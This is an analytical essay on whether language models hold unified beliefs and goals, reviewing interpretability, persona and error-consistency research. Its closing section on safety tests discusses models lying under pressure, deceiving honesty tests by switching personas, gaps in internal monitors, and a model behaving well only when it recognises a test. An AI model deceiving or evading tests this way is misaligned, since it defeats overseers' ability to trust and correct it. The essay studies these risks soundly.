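Perhaps nobody should expect a language model to have a single opinion. Josh Batson of Anthropic, a co-author of the banana study, takes this view in MIT Technology Review's *10 Breakthrough Technologies* (2026). He says that when Claude contradicts itself, it is drawing on two different parts of itself, and he compares it to a book that has pizza as the best food on page 5 and pasta as the best on page 17. In his view, asking what the book really thinks misunderstands what a book is.

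The banana case is a poor example of this. According to the magazine, one part of Claude supplies the fact that bananas are yellow and another supplies the judgment that "Bananas are yellow" is true. But the study traced only the judgment, so it can't show that the two parts are separate. Haiku's answers also didn't conflict.

The Paris case looks more like the book in that both answers are present in the model at once, but a language model also combines them. Page 5 of a book stays the same whatever is on page 17, and no process inside the book combines the two into one recommendation. When Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues amplified the representation of the answer the model had not chosen, the gap between the two answers' logits moved in the intended direction on 67–85% of factual questions, compared with 50% by chance. They counted any movement in that direction, even if the model's answer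 didn't change. In both models, attributing the claim to an encyclopedia shifted the balance further towards the false answer than attributing it to a Reddit post did.

Unlike a book, a model can also revise a provisional answer as it goes, as DeepSeek-R1 did when it dropped an answer that was right only for Python 2.

A narrower version of Batson's point still holds. If different parts of a model settle different kinds of question, there may be no further fact about which answer the model really believes, and its behaviour in one situation may be a poor guide to its behaviour in a similar one. Batson suggests that a conversation could drift until "you're not talking to Claude but something else". This would be a problem for developers, who have to assume something about a model's internal state to predict what it will do.

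### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Under interpretationism, a view associated with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett, a system can have beliefs even if competing pathways produce its behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) summarises the view as holding that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions roughly if and only if its behaviour is well explained by the hypothesis that it has them and is rational. People meet this condition, unlike apples. Dennett called any system whose behaviour fits this description "in the fullest sense of the word a believer". *AI Wellbeing* (2025) applies the idea to simulated characters run by a language model, one of which had the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party.

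According to interpretationism, Haiku believes that bananas are yellow if that hypothesis predicts what it does, whichever attention heads are responsible. When the context conflicts with what a model has memorised, we need to compare its behaviour across prompts. When GPT-5.5 read a document with a false answer, the instructions largely determined whether it gave that answer or the memorised one. A natural explanation is that it believed the memorised answer throughout and followed the instructions. But an irrelevant paragraph about plant cells made Pythia-2.8B much more likely to prefer false capitals, and no sensible set of beliefs and desires would explain that, so interpretationism doesn't attribute beliefs to every model.

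A purely behavioural test for belief may still be too generous. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a reply to everything anyone might type and looks up the right one. Beckmann and Queloz mention this machine as the extreme version of the idea that language models only match patterns. Its replies could perfectly match those of a rational believer, so it would count as having beliefs under the test even though it only looks up stored replies.

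Behaviour also reveals beliefs only in combination with desires. With people, researchers can get round this by paying for accurate forecasts. Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a payment based on the Brier score, where someone who reports a probability *x* receives

1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the claim is true, and 1 − *x*² dollars if it is false

Someone who thinks the claim is 70% likely can expect 79 cents for reporting 70%, but only 70 cents for reporting 100%. No report has a higher expected payment than the honest one. The payment encourages honest reporting only in someone who wants the money. A language model can't receive money, and the models in Smolin and Wilder's bets couldn't spend the points they were given.

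In 2024, Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models' behaviour was too limited to reveal much. But Friedman and Duede (2026), in *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, point out that models can now use search engines, coding tools and email, which gives observers much more behaviour to study. They argue that researchers can't interpret what they find inside a model without first studying its behaviour in many settings. Borrowing a comparison from neuroscience, they say that nobody would discover flight by examining a single ostrich feather.

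Their main example is the difference between believing a claim and accepting it. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, as a lawyer might do with a client's innocence. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay fairly constant across contexts, while acceptance varies with what is at stake. Both can guide behaviour on many subjects, so researchers using a probe could easily mistake one for the other. To tell them apart, they would have to vary the evidence and the practical stakes independently.

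The results for the false claims allow a rough version of this test. Replacing the Reddit post with an encyclopedia, which is stronger evidence, lowered *D* by 0.18 in Gemma and 0.07 in Llama. Telling the model to trust the user instead of itself lowered *D* by 0.48 in Gemma and 0.14 in Llama. The two changes aren't matched in strength, and a model might take the instruction as a hint that the user is well informed. But an instruction to defer mostly gives the model a reason to go along with a claim rather than to believe it, so *D* seems to measure acceptance at least as much as belief.

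Friedman and Duede think researchers can answer many practical questions, such as when to trust a model, by varying its prompts, tools and conversation history, while largely setting aside whether it has mental states. They don't conclude that models have beliefs.

### Standards for an internal state

Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look inside the model, because researchers can read and alter every number there. They would say a model has beliefs if it internally tags sentences as true or false, or with a level of confidence, and uses the tags to work out what to write. Some sceptics object that a language model is built only to predict words. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that tracking the truth may be a good way to do that, just as people came to track the truth in some areas although evolution selected them for reproduction.

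They set four standards for such a tag, each of which a representation can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

| Standard | Requirement | Haiku's features for matching and mismatching claims | "Paris" and "New York" in the conflict case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mostly right where the system should know the answer | Right in the few published examples | "New York" counts as a belief as much as "Paris" |
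| Coherence | Fits logically with related representations | Accepts yellow and rejects red | Both can be present at once |
| Uniformity | Works across different subjects | The same heads seem to check colours and sums | No shared marker of truth across questions |
| Use | Helps to produce the output | Changing what the heads receive reverses the answer | Amplifying one usually shifts the logits |

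Haiku's features come fairly close to a truth tag. But the experiments tested their effect only on yes-or-no answers, so they don't show that Haiku also uses these features when it describes a fruit bowl. Such checks can also be wrong. The small models accepted 5 + 8 = 16 because the same error appeared twice.

The representations of Paris and New York are weaker candidates for beliefs. A representation of New York doesn't indicate whether the city is the capital, and it may be active because the model is rejecting the claim that it is. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues average over all of the reasoning to reduce the effect of passing mentions, but a long argument against New York would still mention it often. They define beliefs by their role in guiding behaviour, which covers only the standard of use.

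Many probing studies show that information is present in a model without showing that the model uses it. Millière and Buckner (2024), in *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II*, compare this to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. A sensitive enough instrument might recover the word from the ripples, but this wouldn't mean that the pond represents the word.

Uniformity is also hard to establish. Friedman and Duede describe an early truth probe that was trained on affirmative statements and failed on negated ones. Later researchers found two directions in models' activations that track truth, one of which depends on whether the statement is affirmative or negated. Even a probe that works on both kinds of statement might be detecting what experts widely believe rather than what is true, since the two match on most test questions.

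These standards apply to a representation, not to the whole model, so a model could have a belief-like representation that Paris is the capital and still answer "New York" because another pathway outweighed it. But a model with a separate truth tag for every type of question would do badly on the uniformity standard, even if all the tags were accurate.

### One believer with fragmented beliefs

People can also have beliefs that contradict each other. In "Logic for Equivocators" (1982), the philosopher David Lewis recalled believing that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east-west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. He changed his mind when he noticed the contradiction. Lewis argued that these beliefs had belonged to different fragments of his belief system, and that he had relied on different fragments in different situations, so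 he never used the whole inconsistent set at once.

Robert Stalnaker, another philosopher, defended a similar view, and a simple model of belief shows why it is attractive. In this model, a person believes whatever is true in every possible situation they haven't ruled out. No situation fits all three of Lewis's beliefs, so combining them would leave him with an empty set of situations. Every claim is trivially true throughout an empty set, so he would have believed everything. Giving each fragment its own set of situations avoids this.

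Fragmentation can explain why recalling a fact and checking it sometimes give different results. Many people struggle to think of an English word ending in "mt" but immediately agree that "dreamt" is one. Similarly, GPT-4o tried to rhyme "out" with "soft", then correctly said that they don't rhyme. Haiku's banana answers would need this explanation only if Haiku could confirm that bananas are yellow but couldn't name their colour, or named a different colour.

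In the Paris case, one fragment might guide the model when it answers from its own knowledge and another when it defers to the user. It would be simpler to say that the model believes the answer is Paris and sometimes goes along with what it is told. A New York fragment would explain more than this only if it also affected related answers, such as where the French parliament meets.

Explaining a model's behaviour by fragments of belief risks explaining any behaviour. Suppose a model answers ten questions that depend on the capital of France, and each answer fits either Paris or New York, giving 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible patterns. A single belief that determines every answer allows only two of them. Two fragments allow four, provided the researcher specifies in advance which questions each one governs. If the researcher can assign questions to fragments after seeing the answers, two fragments can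 fit any of the 1,024 patterns, so they predict nothing.

Lewis's example suggests another test, which is whether a system changes its beliefs when it compares them, as he did. Models do something similar within a conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro's probabilities for related events were far more consistent when Filbry and colleagues asked for them together than in separate conversations. Lewis's correction lasted, but a model starts its next conversation from the same weights, so the inconsistency can return.

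### Reliable mechanisms in control of the answer

Queloz and Beckmann accept that models contain many mechanisms of uneven quality, and ask when their answers nevertheless deserve trust. They compare a model to a jury that works in relays and has nobody in charge, but must still deliver one verdict. Each morning a new panel (a layer) reads some of the notes on a shared table (the residual stream) and adds its own.

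They call this organisation polyphonic, and say that a model understands what it is doing in a given case if it meets four conditions:

- The model contains sound mechanisms, which track the parts of the subject that matter for the task.
- The case activates those mechanisms.
- The model applies them correctly to the case.
- They control the answer, instead of losing out to less reliable mechanisms.

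A small model trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan shows why the third condition is needed. The model did badly when researchers forced it to take detours, and they concluded that it was far from recovering the true street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later extracted an accurate map from its activations. On unfamiliar routes, the model represented its own position on the map too weakly, so it sometimes made impossible turns even though the map was right.

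Queloz and Beckmann warn against two fallacies. The localisation fallacy is to conclude that a model doesn't understand certain cases of a task because it handles them without the sound circuit researchers found for that task. Another sound circuit may have produced the answers. The heuristic exclusion fallacy is to conclude that an answer doesn't come from understanding because a crude shortcut helped produce it. Haiku's rough estimate of 36 + 59 is such a shortcut, but it helps the model reach the right answer.

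In the banana case, it would be a localisation fallacy to argue that Haiku doesn't know what colour bananas are because it names the colour without using the heads that check it. That inference is invalid however often models have alternative circuits. The evidence for such circuits is thinner than Queloz and Beckmann suggest. They rely heavily on the GPT-2 circuits found by Chen and colleagues, but removing one of those circuits left the model close to guessing.

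Their account can't be applied to the Paris case until someone specifies the task. If the task is to name the real capital, a sound memory pathway was active but didn't determine the output. If the task is to report what the BBC supposedly said, the pathway that copies "New York" is the sound one, and it did determine the output. Understanding can reasonably depend on the task, but a person's belief about the capital of France doesn't normally change with the question.

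Queloz and Beckmann define understanding, and mention only in a footnote that polyphony also complicates attributions of belief. Their definition would need changes to cover belief, because it requires accuracy and beliefs can be false. Someone can sincerely believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia, even though that belief doesn't come from a mechanism that tracks the facts. A version for belief could keep the conditions about activation and control but would have to drop the accuracy requirement.

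### Divided human minds

Human minds also seem to consist of many processes. Marvin Minsky described the mind as a society of simple agents, and Daniel Kahneman distinguished fast thinking from slow. Different structures in the brain can perform the same function. People still have beliefs, so consisting of many processes doesn't seem to rule out having them.

Queloz and Beckmann answer that treating a person as a single mind works in practice. Someone who can explain a subject can usually also apply it and spot mistakes in it, so one ability is good evidence of the others. They think the structure of the brain only partly explains this, because people can also repair gaps in their understanding. People often find that they understand a familiar device less well than they thought when they have to explain how it works. But someone who half remembers Kepler's laws, for example, can write down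 the pieces, use them to predict a planet's position, and revise them until they fit together. Queloz and Beckmann argue that current models coordinate their abilities less reliably.

This makes the difference between people and models a matter of degree, and Queloz and Beckmann don't measure it by giving both the same tasks. They acknowledge that much of their evidence comes from small models. In Smolin and Wilder's tests, one number predicted the answers of the most capable models much better than those of weaker ones, so the contrast with people may be smaller for the best current models than for Llama-3.1-8B.

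Better coordination may not require new abilities. Queloz and Beckmann cite a 2026 experiment by Venhoff and colleagues on a model that had not yet been trained to reason at length. The model already had the internal patterns for steps such as planning, checking and backtracking. Using a simple classifier to choose the next step and nudge the model towards it closed most of the gap between this model and a fully trained reasoning model.

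### Weights, instances and personas

Each of these accounts must specify what holds the beliefs, and that choice affects what counts as a contradiction. It is natural to attribute the belief that bananas are yellow to the weights, because they carry the information into every conversation. But a prompt can't make the weights believe that the capital of France is New York, because processing a prompt doesn't change them. Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues therefore study beliefs that form within a single context, which makes the instance the believer.

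Suppose two people use the same model at the same time. One pastes in the false BBC report and gets "New York", while the other gets "Paris". If the beliefs belong to the weights, the model has contradicted itself. If they belong to each instance, two believers disagree because they have read different things, as people often do. Inconsistency between conversations is therefore evidence against unified beliefs in the weights but not in an instance, while inconsistency within one conversation is evidence against both.

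If beliefs belong to individual instances of a model, tests done before release are harder to rely on. The tested instances end with their conversations, and the results apply to later instances only as far as the shared weights make them alike.

A persona can appear in many instances, because developers train the same assistant character into the weights. But an interpretationist who looked only at a persona's in-character answers might attribute too many beliefs to it. For example, a model playing Charles Darwin talks as if it believed in the luminiferous ether. When Sturgeon and colleagues challenged models fine-tuned on in-character answers, the models usually abandoned their characters' false claims, which suggests that this lighter training doesn't give a persona those beliefs. Models with deeper character training usually stood by the claims, which makes it more plausible that the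 persona has beliefs of its own.

Personas also have some basis inside the model. MIT Technology Review reports that OpenAI researchers found ten parts of a model that seemed to represent toxic or sarcastic characters it had learned from the internet. Training the model on something as narrow as bad legal advice made all ten more active. The "something else" that Batson imagines taking over a conversation might be such a character. It would run on the same weights as Claude, so it could behave very differently and still answer that bananas are yellow.

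## Whether such a system can have unified goals

Pathways that produce different answers to a factual question can still serve the same goal. Suppose a model is booking a flight for a diplomat who has a meeting in Poland's capital, and its prompt contains the false statement that the capital is London. The memory pathway would lead the model to book a flight to Warsaw and the context pathway would lead it to book one to London, but either booking would be an attempt to get the diplomat to the meeting. A model could also have consistent beliefs about Poland but inconsistent goals, so that it might help one diplomat reach Warsaw and deliberately send the next to the wrong city.

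The best evidence of a unified goal would be a model adapting its actions to keep serving the same end when circumstances change. For example, a model trying to get someone to a meeting in Warsaw should look for a train if the airport closes, and change the booking if the meeting moves to Kraków. A model that had only learned to book flights to capitals would do neither. Most of the existing evidence is less direct.

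### Preferences that fit one ranking

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders, then fitted scores to the outcomes so that

P(choosing *x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

Here μ is an outcome's average score, σ² is how much that score varies, and Φ is the cumulative bell curve, which turns the gap between two outcomes' averages into a probability (50% when the averages are equal). If the fitted scores also predict choices left out of the fitting, the model's preferences are close to a single ranking.

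The fit was better in larger models. The largest models had circular preferences (preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*) in fewer than 1% of sampled triples, while random choices would give 25%. Larger models also tended to value a gamble at close to the average value of its possible results, weighted by probability. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a museum fire, the largest models named their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

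A coherent ranking might only reflect common opinion. Different models' rankings became more alike with scale, which Mazeika and colleagues attribute to overlapping training data. Averaging over both orders of the options also hides one kind of inconsistency, because a model that always chose the first option would appear indifferent between every pair.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They fitted rankings of outcomes for seven models, and the rankings predicted 94% of the choices held back for testing. They then had the models write essays, translations, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures for an imaginary competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of lives in a named country. Three other language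 models judged pairs of entries without seeing the promised outcomes.

| Comparison | How often the first version won, excluding ties |
|---|---|
| High-ranked outcome against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against not doing so | 76.8% |
| Calling the model "world-class" against calling it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The models could clearly write better essays when urged to, but the prospect of an outcome they preferred, even saving 1,000 lives, made no detectable difference to their writing. Letting them reason before writing did not help either.

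This is good evidence that the rankings did not motivate the models in these tasks. It is weaker evidence against a unified goal, because a model that aimed to do every task well would also ignore the prize. The worse writing when outcomes were harmful suggests that consequences sometimes matter, but it could also be a partial refusal, because the researchers chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid. The researchers did not test the most capable models available.

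Preferences may predict some kinds of conduct better than others. Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues in which models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusals, but had mixed or no effects on task performance. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) measured how often models lie under pressure. Models that ranked honest actions further above dishonest ones lied less. But this result compares different models, and honesty training could affect both how a model ranks actions and how often it lies.

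A single set of values is also harder to fit to amounts than to rankings. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, had language models estimate what a person would pay for various items. The difference between two items' prices should equal the payment that would make the person indifferent to swapping them. No single set of values faithfully reproduced the models' answers. But these were judgments about somebody else's preferences, so they are weak evidence about whether the models have goals of their own.

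### A character selected by training

A persona could have goals even if the network that produces it has none. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that models learn to simulate many characters while learning to predict text, because predicting a story requires some account of what its characters want. Later training selects and refines one character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

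On this view, each training example is evidence about what kind of character would give that reply. Here is an illustration with made-up numbers. Suppose a model initially gives 90% to the Assistant being careful and 10% to it being malicious. A careful assistant would write insecure code unasked 1% of the time, and a malicious one 50% of the time. After one such reply, Bayes' rule gives

P(malicious | insecure code) = (0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 85%

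If the user had asked for insecure code, both characters would probably have written it, and the 10% would barely change. Experiments follow this pattern. Training a model to write insecure code can make it express a wish to harm people, but not when the training prompts explicitly request insecure code. Marks and colleagues think later training is probably not all this kind of updating, since it also creates some new internal representations.

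If the network is simulating a character, the Assistant, that character could provide a fairly unified set of goals despite competing pathways underneath. In one contradiction discussed by proponents of this theory, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its reasoning that 3 + 5 = 8 was correct, began its answer by saying it was incorrect, and then corrected itself. Their suggested explanation is that the network expected the Assistant both to answer no to simple arithmetic questions and to be knowledgeable. Nothing in the exchange suggests two goals. But explaining such lapses as poor simulation makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any strange behaviour could be explained that way.

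The Assistant character is also not completely stable. Marks and colleagues cite Lu and colleagues, who found that during some conversations, including emotional ones, a model's internal activity moved away from the region associated with the Assistant and the model behaved less like the Assistant. Marks and colleagues also describe several possibilities for whether anything besides the Assistant has goals, and leave the question open.

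| View | Possible source of goals besides the Assistant |
|---|---|
| Operating system | None, because the network only runs the simulation |
| Router | A simple mechanism that switches between characters |
| Actor | Another human-like character who is playing the Assistant |
| Narrative | The direction of the story, in which a helpful assistant might later become corrupt |
| Shoggoth (named after a fictional monster) | The network itself, whose goals may be alien |

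The router is most relevant to competing pathways. A model trained to keep users engaged might learn to switch characters until one holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then pursue engagement even if none of its characters cared about it.

One experiment found that the Assistant's preferences affected text the Assistant was not supposed to be writing. Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished message from a user, in which a coin flip would decide between an easy dice problem and a program for poisoning a city's water supply. Claude completed the message with the result that led to the dice problem 88% of the time and the other result 1% of the time. Across 50 such prompts, the version of the model from before its later training typically gave each result about a 50% chance.

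This comes closer to the flight-booking test than the rankings do, because the same preference influenced an unfamiliar kind of action. But training a model to avoid harmful text might also make it avoid any wording that leads to such text, without giving it a broader goal. Marks and colleagues think that the result counts against treating the trained network as a pure predictor, but that several of the other views can explain it.

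### Errors that vary between attempts

The strongest recent case against coherent goals comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They asked whether models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by doing different things on each attempt. They sampled at least 30 responses to most questions and divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average response, and variance is how much its responses differ from that average. The study's main measure, error-incoherence, is variance divided by total error.

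In their coding tests, if a model's program fails an automatic check with probability *e*, then bias² is *e*², variance is *e*(1 − *e*), and error-incoherence on that check is 1 − *e*. Two models can therefore both fail half the time across many checks but differ in error-incoherence. It is 0% for a model that always fails the same half and 50% for a model that has a 50% chance of failing each check.

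Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, coding and questions about AI safety. Errors were less consistent on questions that prompted longer reasoning. Even among attempts at the same question, those with longer reasoning were less consistent, though about equally accurate. Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones the trend was noisy and leaned the other way. They conclude that failures of advanced AI may resemble industrial accidents more than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

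However, inconsistent errors don't imply several goals. In the study's artificial task, the researchers trained small transformers to imitate a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. There was only one goal to learn, but as the models grew, variance made up more of their remaining error. Hägele and colleagues interpret this as the models learning the right objective faster than they learn to pursue it reliably over many steps.

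A model with several goals can also make consistent errors. Suppose a model helps most users but sabotages anyone who mentions a particular company. It would respond to the same prompt the same way each time, so its errors would count as bias, even though it pursued different goals for different people.

In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* (2026), a blogger writing as RobertM objects that the measure does not capture how large the errors are. A program that fails a check only 1% of the time has an error-incoherence of 99% on that check. RobertM also reads most of the results on model size as showing either no change or greater consistency. One of the researchers replied that a more precise name would be "cross-sample error-consistency", and that the study did not cover other kinds of coherence.

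The finding about longer reasoning may have another explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that, for many questions, a long argument can make more of the answer options seem plausible than a short one can. If so, longer attempts would give more varied answers because of the questions rather than because the model is unstable.

### Dividing a model into subagents

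If a model did contain several agents, a theory would be needed of how they combine. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, offer one, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They define an agent as a set of probabilities over outcomes, and treat the outcomes it considers likely as the ones it favours. Several agents combine into one by the rule

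*P*(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × *P*₁(*o*)^β₁ × *P*₂(*o*)^β₂ × …

Here β₁, β₂ and so on are weights that sum to one, and *Z* makes the combined probabilities sum to one. An agent benefits from joining if the average of log *P*ᵢ(*o*) is higher under the combined probabilities than under its own.

The main result is that combining can benefit every member when there are at least three outcomes, but not when there are only two. With two outcomes, the combined probability always falls between the members' own. If one agent gives an outcome 60% and another gives it 80%, combining them with equal weights gives about 71%, which is worse for the second agent. If the agents favour opposite outcomes, combining makes both worse off.

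A third outcome makes a compromise possible. In the following invented example, both agents have equal weight.

| Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 95.3% |
| B | 29.9% | 0.1% | 2.4% |
| C | 0.1% | 29.9% | 2.4% |

Both agents favour A, and combining them makes A much more likely because each nearly rules out the other's second choice. The average log score rises from −0.62 to −0.53 for both.

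The theory fits language models in one respect, because adding logits amounts to multiplying probabilities in this way. After some rescaling, the memory and context pathways in the Warsaw and London example would therefore count as subagents. But the definition requires little, since the context pathway would meet it even if it only copies a city's name.

Lee and colleagues also prove that anything they define as an agent can be divided into any number of distinct subagents. Their definition includes even a fair coin, whose 50% chance of heads is an equal combination of one agent that gives heads an 80% chance and another that gives it 20%, or of a pair that give it 90% and 10%. Nothing inside the coin corresponds to either pair, so the proof can't show that a neural network contains subagents. Lee and colleagues say that the components need not match any identifiable circuit or persona.

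The same caution applies to their account of the Waluigi effect, in which training a model to be helpful can make it easier to elicit a hostile character. They prove that if the weight on a friendly component rises while the model's overall behaviour stays nearly the same, other components' weights must change to compensate. Under their assumptions, an opposed component must gain weight. The proof does not show that real models have such components. To find one, researchers would need to identify a part of the model that promotes the same end in different circumstances, and show that strengthening it changes the model's actions accordingly.

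### Consequences for safety tests

Honesty tests compare a model's statements with its beliefs, so they need a way to elicit those beliefs. Ren and colleagues' benchmark, MASK, contains 1,500 cases in which a prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood. The researchers separately ask about the same fact three times in neutral terms, and they add two related questions for yes-or-no facts. If the neutral answers conflict, they record that the model has no belief and don't count its statement as a lie.

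The consistency check is a sensible precaution, and larger models passed it more often. But MASK's honesty score is the share of cases without a lie, so a model with inconsistent answers can score well without being more truthful. MASK also puts the neutral questions to a different instance of the model from the one that made the statement. Ren and colleagues avoided prompts that offered new evidence, to make it less likely that the pressure had changed the model's belief. When they asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had lied, its answers matched their classification 84% of the time.

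A model could also deceive without any persona lying. Marks and colleagues imagine a model that can simulate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train it to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would sincerely deny knowing the results, and would give the same answer to a neutral question about them. Because his answers are consistent, an honesty test would detect no lie, even though the model could have given the results as Alice.

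A model that behaves well when asked one kind of question may not do so when asked another. Mazeika and colleagues inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but they say the model may deny this preference if asked directly. Developers who trained only the direct answer might leave the choices unchanged. Internal monitoring can be incomplete in a similar way. Changing "Spanish" to "French" in Claude's workspace changed which author it named but not the language in which it continued a passage, so a monitor that read only the workspace could miss information that guides the writing.

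Greater coherence would make all of these tests more informative, because a model's behaviour in one situation would better predict its behaviour in others. It would also make a model with a wrong goal pursue that goal more consistently. In a reply under RobertM's post, one of the researchers behind the Hot Mess study argues that inconsistent bad behaviour is preferable, since it is less likely to persist across instances and over time. The study also warns that if developers train for the wrong objective, more capable models may pursue it more reliably.

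Inconsistent behaviour is harder to catch, however. If a model did something harmful in one conversation out of 1,000, a hundred test conversations would have about a 10% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). A model that always pursued a harmful goal would fail the first test, unless it recognised the test and behaved well until it was over. RobertM complains that the Hot Mess study rules out this kind of deception by assumption. The researcher replies that a deceptive model would consistently bring about the wrong outcome, so its errors would count as bias. That is true when the model acts on its goal, but there would be no errors to measure in the tests it recognised.
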